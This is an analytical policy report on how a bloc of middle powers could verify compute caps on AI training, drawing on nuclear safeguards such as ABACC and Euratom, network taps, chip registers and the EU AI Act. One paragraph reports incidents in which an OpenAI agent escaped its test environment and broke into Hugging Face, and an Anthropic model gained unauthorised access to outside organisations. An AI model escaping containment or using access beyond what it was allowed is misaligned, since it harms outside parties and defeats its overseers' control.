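When nuclear material moves between sites, the sender and the receiver each record the quantity, and inspectors compare the two figures. A training run moves between sites as a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. A regional agency could require every checkpoint to carry a record of the computing already used to train it, and could add up the figures from all its members, which no national regulator could do alone. This idea is an inference from nuclear practice, and it would fail if one stage of the run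 took place outside the bloc and the company lied about that stage.

### Accounting for what the chips did

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which applies the idea of a material balance to the work itself. The operator keeps a log of every job. Inspectors verify as many entries as they can, then calculate what remains:

unexplained computing = (number of chips × useful speed × time) − computing in verified jobs

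If the unexplained compute is less than the cap, the site cannot have hidden a forbidden run in that period. A cluster of 10,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so inspectors would need to explain only about a fifth of that compute to rule out a secret run of 10^26. For 100,000 chips, they would need to explain 92 percent. Although chips can be counted individually, accounting for their compute is like accounting for bulk nuclear material, where the same percentage error matters more at a bigger plant.

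How fast a cluster can do useful work is also uncertain. Chips wait for data and some jobs run inefficiently, so an operator could exaggerate the inefficiency and run a second job on the spare capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Inspectors would need to predict how fast a given job could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

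Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them.

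A middle-power bloc could not use all six equally well. It would have less intelligence than the great powers, and it would largely have to trust foreign designers about the features inside the chips. Taps and sensors would suit it better, because its own engineers could design, buy and test them.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple monitoring hardware in each data centre with a separate computing centre that all the parties have inspected. This separate centre would rerun selected work and report only whether the declaration about that work was true.

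Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, explains in more detail how such a check could work:

1. A tap on the cable between a group of chips and the outside world copies all the data that passes.
2. The tap converts each block of data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
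3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on the site.
4. Those computers, some of which the operator trusts and some of which the inspectors trust, repeat the calculation and compare results.
5. If they agree, they release a minimal verdict, such as confirmation that the declared job produced the recorded data.

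An operator who cannot produce the matching data fails the check. The design does not need a chip that both sides trust, and Cankaya thinks rival states could hardly ever agree on one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap that works on the same principle on every wire that carries information in or out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses similar equipment to limit how much a secret job could send out. The more accurately an approved calculation predicts the outgoing data, the less of that data could carry hidden results from another calculation. The limit would matter less to an owner willing to use a secret model only inside the building.

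Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the initial cost of taps on outside connections is under 0.01 percent of the data centre's. However, a training run exchanges most of its data inside the cluster, where traffic is far heavier and taps are harder to install. Inspectors could isolate a few hundred chips to check how a company serves a model, but they might have to isolate the entire cluster to check training. The cheapest taps are therefore better for checking deployment than for checking compliance with a training cap.

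The statistics of sampling are more encouraging. If a share *p* of the records is false, inspectors who check *n* records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data centre is. With a hundred such checks, the same confidence applies only to a limit of about 3 percent, but that may be enough to verify a cap on computing. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 3 percent of a year's computing is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of a 10^26 cap. Inspectors would have to sample in proportion to the computing used, not by job, because one enormous run could be a single line in the log. They would still need the balance of chip-hours to show that the log was complete.

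Cankaya doubts that checking totals would be enough, and wants evidence of every calculation a model performs so that inspectors can later test for banned uses or unapproved models. That standard suits the agreement Cankaya has in mind between the United States, China and others, which might regulate what AI does as well as how developers train it. A bloc that had promised only a register and a cap could accept much less evidence.

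Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding some of this accounting by having operators divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would check the cabling and the equipment that limits its speed, without reading any code. This is the proposal closest to a nuclear seal. The arrangement would suit companies that only serve models, but it would be very restrictive for those that lawfully train models below the cap.

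### What exists and what is missing

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, and that better physical access could often make up for missing technology. By late 2026, some of the hardware had reached the pilot stage.

| Task | Method | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | Visits, serial numbers and cameras | Ready |
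| Learn from insiders | Interviews and protected reporting | Ready, given the right laws |
| Prevent large training runs | Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Locate chips remotely | Chips that answer timed signals from known places | Needs better protection for the secret key in each chip |
| Confirm declared jobs | Taps and repeated calculations | Small pilots |
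| Rerun secret work | A computing centre that all parties trust | Still to be built |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes two of the pilots. Amodo is building a system of taps and repeated calculations for a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which is the kind of evidence the field has lacked. The paper also reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's optimism is unsurprising, since it sells this kind of engineering. Both pilots are still much smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

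Two other approaches could reduce the need for trusted equipment. Some chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are generally unsuitable for the largest models. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Even that speed might be useful if only a random sample of calculations had to be proved, but such proofs do not yet reproduce exactly how AI chips round their numbers.

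Cankaya expects no seal or similar device to fully protect against a highly capable state in the near future, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the monitoring equipment for as long as it is in use.

### What a small staff could do

An agency the size of ABACC could certainly count chips. ABACC has a secretariat of twelve, about a hundred part-time inspectors and roughly $5 million a year to cover 75 facilities. If it takes five minutes to find a server and read its serial numbers, a sample of 60 servers takes five hours, or about a day for two inspectors. Visiting 75 sites three times a year would then take 450 inspector-days, fewer than the 543 ABACC used in 2024. Samples of 580 servers would take about 2,700 inspector-days. Technicians could also fit seals, maintain cameras and check the links between groups of chips.

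Designing the monitoring equipment requires people who understand chips, networks and cryptography well enough to anticipate how a government might attack it, and AI companies compete for the same people. If each cost $500,000 a year, ABACC's entire budget would pay for ten. Borrowing staff would help, as it does for ABACC, but companies may not want to lend their best security engineers to an agency that inspects them. It would be more realistic for national laboratories and universities to design and test the equipment, and for the agency's own staff to buy, install and run it.

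Under Cankaya's plan, every monitored data centre might need its own secure room for repeating calculations, and guarding these rooms could cost more than designing them. ABACC kept up an almost continuous presence at one Brazilian power station for a few months in 2024, but could not have done the same at 75 sites. A single shared computing centre would be far easier to guard, but companies would have to send it some of their most sensitive data. Cankaya leaves the choice between the two open.

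Within the bloc, Britain, Canada and Japan do not expect one another to attack the monitoring equipment with their best hackers, as the rivals in most of these proposals would. They might therefore accept a single device that their laboratories had tested together. That would be cheaper and quicker to install than a system designed for countries that do not trust one another's chips, but it would do less to convince China.

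The nuclear agencies' experience may be most useful when a check fails. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory, and that the mismatch alone does not show which. ABACC's secretariat acts as a buffer in such cases, but a compute agency could handle far more of them. If one honest check in a thousand failed for technical reasons, 3,000 checks at each of 75 sites would produce about 225 false alarms per round, far too many for a staff of twelve to investigate. With 100 checks at each site, there would be seven or eight.

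## What a middle-power AI inspectorate could verify

The sixth premise is that middle powers hold enough compute, or enough control over something the leading developers need, for the agency's findings to matter. Argentina and Brazil met the equivalent condition when they founded ABACC, because they and their companies owned the plants it inspected. But the largest data centre in a middle power today may well belong to an American company.

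### Where the chips are and who controls them

Published shares of world compute measure different things. *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, sorts large clusters by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about Europe's future, projects regional shares by electrical capacity.

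| What the figure measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips, end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% | the rest, including smaller American firms |
| Forecast share of capacity, 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | about 16% |

China's current share is about 5 percent by computing power but 11 percent by electricity use, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The middle powers have small shares on any of these measures. Europe has roughly 5 percent of the total, while Google alone has about 25 percent, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

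Middle powers could host far more capacity within a few years. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. It also counts nearly 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though companies may never build some of them. Middle powers' share of the world total would still rise only modestly, because the United States and China are building too.

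A country that hosts chips may not control them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, those run by American companies accounted for 56 percent of the investment and those run by host-country companies for 19 percent. The remaining 25 percent was in projects whose operators the researchers could not identify.

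If the same proportions held for the 16 percent of world compute that Europe 2031 expects outside the United States and China, American companies would operate about 9 of those 16 percentage points and local companies about 3. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the data are two years old, include some projects in China, and use investment as a rough stand-in for computing power. But even if the local share were twice as large, most of the sites a middle-power inspectorate visited would belong to companies that answer to another government.

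According to Richardson and colleagues, a state can claim authority over a data centre either because the building is on its territory or because the company operating it is its national. The AI developer is often a separate company, since Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from cloud companies. For a training run in France, for example, the operator could be Microsoft and the developer OpenAI. An inspectorate would do well to ask both the operator and the developer for a declaration and compare the two.

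### The EU AI Act beside Euratom

The nearest existing arrangement is the European Union's AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Developers may exceed that threshold, but they must then also assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. They can try to rebut the presumption. Most large developers follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories record the compute and energy they used for each model, keep these records for ten years and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

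The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the main ones, which are to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act and the Euratom Treaty both let officials in Brussels deal directly with companies, but they differ on most other points.

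| | Euratom | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must declare | Anyone holding nuclear material in a member state | Any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model |
| What they declare | The site's design and each movement of material | The model's design, data, energy use and compute |
| Physical access | Inspectors may enter at all times, wherever the material is | No right to enter a data centre and count chips |
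| Independent measurement | Samples, seals, cameras and the Commission's own laboratories | Tests of the model itself, with access to its source code if needed |
| Penalties | Warnings, an outside administrator, removal of material | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Outside check | The IAEA | None |

The lack of physical access matters most for compute. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 and escape the presumption, and nobody from Brussels could visit the cluster to find out. The AI Office does have one paper check. Training a standard model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) it learns from:

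training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a much lower declared figure would look odd. But the same company supplies the parameter count, the token count and the compute figure, and could make them agree. Euratom officials had a similar problem in 1968, when consistent paperwork hid the disappearance of 200 tonnes of uranium.

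So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September, which could be a second batch. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

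Two incidents that summer provided the first real test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models a company puts on the EU market, and these failures happened during internal testing.

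By late November the Commission had sent further questions, but no fine or recall appears to have followed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop ways to verify claims, such as those about compute use, which would bring the Act closer to Euratom.

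Giving the AI Office Euratom's right of entry would help only in part. The AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe, wherever they train their models, but a right of entry would cover only data centres in Europe. For a model trained in Texas and sold in Paris, the Office would still have to rely on the company's word unless the EU made inspection abroad a condition of sale. No published proposal appears to model such a change on Euratom, and the US government would probably treat it as a trade dispute.

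### Checking members' own commitments

The simplest role for an inspectorate would be the one ABACC performs, checking that members keep their promises to one another. The obvious objection is that it would be inspecting countries that nobody is worried about. No middle power hosts a frontier developer, and Schwab and colleagues found that few have binding rules to enforce.

But if Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's compute, Europe's 5 percent share is about a million. A tenth of that could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Rubin chips are several times faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 105 days. Middle powers could therefore break a serious cap, even though they could not win a race with the United States.

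*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would put Washington and Beijing in charge, estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Someone would therefore have to check the middle powers during a joint pause, and they might prefer to do it themselves.

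### Inspecting foreign-owned data centres on members' soil

An inspectorate with authority over American-owned sites could cover several times more compute than one limited to local companies. The host government has a sound legal claim to that authority, and it controls planning permission, the grid connection and the land. Inspecting these sites appears, at first sight, to be the most valuable of the four roles.

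It is also the one most likely to provoke the United States. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users until the order ended. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says a middle-power coalition could face new licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security ties. American companies could also build their next data centres in countries with looser requirements. Because an operator answers to two governments, the United States might forbid it to hand over the records.

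Euratom is a partial precedent for inspecting American-owned facilities. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel company's Lingen plant under outside administrators, even though the company had an American parent. The host country's law backed the inspectors, and other plants in the Community faced the same rules. But the American government also wanted Euratom's inspections, because they helped protect uranium it had sold. A middle-power inspectorate would have to offer Washington a similar benefit. The most promising is probably a count of the chips, since the United States already worries about Nvidia chips disappearing from foreign data centres. A register showing that the chips were still in place would serve both Washington and the host government, and inspectors would not need to see any customer's work.

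Common rules would also make it harder for a company to win looser terms from one host country by threatening to build in another. This would work only if the rules covered most of the attractive sites, and the Gulf states, which plan some of the largest, have little obvious reason to join.

### Tracking chips through their suppliers

Middle powers control several stages of chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Japan supplies materials and other equipment, and South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control. Belfield proposes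 registering every advanced chip under a unique identity, then conducting random audits of who holds it.

An agency the size of ABACC could keep track of ASML's lithography machines. Europe 2031 projects that there will be about 700 of them by 2031, with a theoretical capacity to make 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth of AI chips from 2026 to 2031. That averages a little over one gigawatt per machine, so even one machine at an undeclared factory would matter. The machines are enormous and depend on ASML for maintenance, which makes them hard to hide from the company, though not necessarily from others.

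Memory sales would give a second count. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if Korean companies sold 5 million stacks for H100s, manufacturers could have made at most a million H100s from them. The bloc could then compare estimated production with the chips on everyone's registers, as a material balance for the whole industry. The gap would show roughly how many chips were unaccounted for, but not where they were.

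The bloc would have difficulty tracing chips from the machines that make them to the people who buy them. American companies design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, so neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government would see who bought them. Without records from Taiwan and from designers such as Nvidia, the bloc could estimate world production but could not trace a shipment. The count would also miss some of China's own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, possibly falling to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Within China, though, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, so the count would be weakest in the country that outsiders most wanted to check.

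Beijing might not see this kind of tracking as neutral. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, as International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales* recounts. That agreement, the best-known use of this leverage, served American policy. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Recording sales is much milder than blocking them, and would be easier to defend if the bloc published its totals and applied the same reporting rules to American buyers.

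### Inspectors for Washington and Beijing

The fourth role is to supply inspectors whom both the United States and China would accept, because each would rather not let the other's engineers into its data centres. An inspector from a country with no frontier company has less use for what they see, just as Argentine inspectors had little use for Brazil's centrifuge design.

The superpowers may not want a middle-power go-between, since states in past bilateral treaties nearly always inspected each other directly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings Chinese and Western researchers together to consider what the two countries could verify with each other. The candidates for a go-between are also mostly American allies, so China could reasonably doubt that a Canadian inspector would be more neutral than an American one.

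A more modest version seems possible, in which the middle powers certify what happens on their own territory. Chinese companies rent computing abroad, and the US government would like to know how much they use. The Chinese government has similar reasons to ask about American clusters outside the United States. An agency in the host country could answer both questions by the same method and give both governments the same report. It would not need permission to enter data centres inside the United States or China, and it could build a track record before anyone asked it to do more.

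Canada has shown some interest in talking to both sides. In November 2026, around the time he met Xi Jinping, Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed methods for monitoring AI, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The official Canadian account included no mechanism or timetable.

### What the existing proposals would need

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most ambitious plan for middle powers. Members of its proposed agreement would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the agreement, then escalate to sanctions and economic isolation if those countries breached agreed limits. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population,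 so no superpower would have to join at the start.

The plan leaves verification to a separate framework, such as the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because members are supposed to impose each penalty together and predictably. They would first have to agree that a violation had occurred. The accused would probably be the United States or China, where members have no right of entry and would depend largely on satellites. A middle-power inspectorate would therefore have its weakest evidence in the cases that carry the heaviest penalties. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time, and a doubtful finding would give a hesitant government a justification for leaving.

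Other proposals call for middle powers to build AI together. *Access is Not Safety*, written by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, suggests that mid-sized economies form a partnership to pool chips, energy, talent and data. They think newer distributed training methods could let data centres in several countries work on one model, although nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models. Pooling would still leave Europe with only about a tenth of the United States' operating AI compute.

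Brookings is more cautious. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea combine their strengths in robotics and industrial AI and use binding public procurement to create a market, but it does not expect them to match either superpower. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* advises against developing frontier AI at all, because catching up with the United States looks too hard. It recommends seeking leverage from factories, batteries and semiconductors instead.

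None of these proposals is mainly about inspection, but the Uppsala plan would create a practical need for it. If Sweden promised 20,000 chips to a joint training run and France promised 50,000, each would want to know that the other had delivered them, and that no partner had taken an early copy of the model or used the shared cluster for something else. A common ledger would show whether the chips had been delivered, and records of what the chips did would help detect unauthorized copying or use. Sharing costs and benefits would give friendly countries a reason to inspect each other that they otherwise lack.

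CFG's idea of Europe as a verification broker comes closest to the fourth role. Europe has a large market, real legal powers and long experience of nuclear inspection. But it has no inspectors for compute, and a broker needs something tested to offer. Europe has also moved closer to one of the two parties it would serve.

### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to models. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups.

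Countries may find it harder to belong to both groups, or to one of them and a third. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover an independent inspectorate of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter had been sent.

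Pax Silica might also take over supplier tracking. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials from ten countries, including the United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories include several of the countries that a middle-power agency would most want to involve. These countries could join a chip register under Pax Silica more easily, but the US government would then see the records first, and the Chinese government would have no reason to believe them.

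There is also some demand for a body outside both groups. In September 2026, 20 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The signatories included Canada, Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission. On the day of the request, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

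Canada has since pressed for a "technology stability board", and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need urgent on 3 December (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In November, Canada signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Agreement with the developers could make inspections easier to arrange, but none of these statements obliges anyone to open a data centre to inspectors.

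### Which countries could start, and what they would gain

ABACC grew out of compatible accounting systems, confidence between leaders and a willingness to accept inspectors. Argentina and Brazil also each had a reason to look closely at the other. No published source appears to rank possible AI blocs by these conditions, so the comparison below is an inference.

| Possible members | Compatible accounting | Confidence and willingness | Reason to watch each other |
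|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Common rules for models, none for chips | High for nuclear inspection, untested for compute | Mostly commercial |
| Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea | None yet | Close ties, but no agreed plan | Weak |
| Japan and South Korea alone | None yet | Good enough to begin, less certain to last | Competing industries of similar standing |
| Signatories of the September statement | Mainly among the European members | They asked for verification in principle | Weak |
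| Argentina and Brazil | Excellent for uranium, none for chips | Proven by ABACC | Weak while they have little compute |

Japan and South Korea look most like Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s. They are neighbours with a difficult history, each has a national AI programme to protect, and neither is far ahead of the other. However, both rely on American chips and military protection, and neither seems worried about what models the other is training. Their rivalry is commercial, so each might worry more about inspections leaking its trade secrets than about the other breaking its commitments.

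The EU is the better place to start because more of what an inspectorate needs already exists there. It has a court, direct authority over companies, rules requiring developers to declare compute, and a Commission that employs inspectors to check uranium. Its members would have to require declarations from data-centre owners too and create a right of entry. The result would resemble Euratom more than ABACC. Other countries could then join by agreeing with the EU to recognise each other's inspections, without accepting its court. Argentina and Brazil might be useful partners for a small trial, since both have experience of peer inspection and Brazil has announced two very large data centres.

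Reassurance alone would probably not persuade governments to join. Belfield proposes rewarding compliance with access to advanced chips, but a middle-power bloc can't promise chips that American companies design. The bloc could jointly buy a reserve of chips, as Brookings suggests, and let only inspected members draw on it. It could also give only members access to a joint AI model like the one the Uppsala researchers propose.

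Inspection might also help secure access to American models. Europe's cybersecurity agency and NATO received access to Claude Mythos 5 on 2 June 2026 and lost it ten days later under the American order, which lasted until 1 July. An inspected bloc could show that its data centres were secure and that the chips it had bought were where they should be. That would give Washington one less reason to cut off its access, although it would not bind the American government.

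A government could instead seek those benefits directly from the United States. Chatham House describes an option in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A small country that wants chips next year may prefer this to waiting for a new inspectorate. The bloc's offer would appeal more to countries that already have something to lose if the guarantee fails, such as France, Japan or South Korea. These are also the countries with enough compute to make inspection worthwhile.
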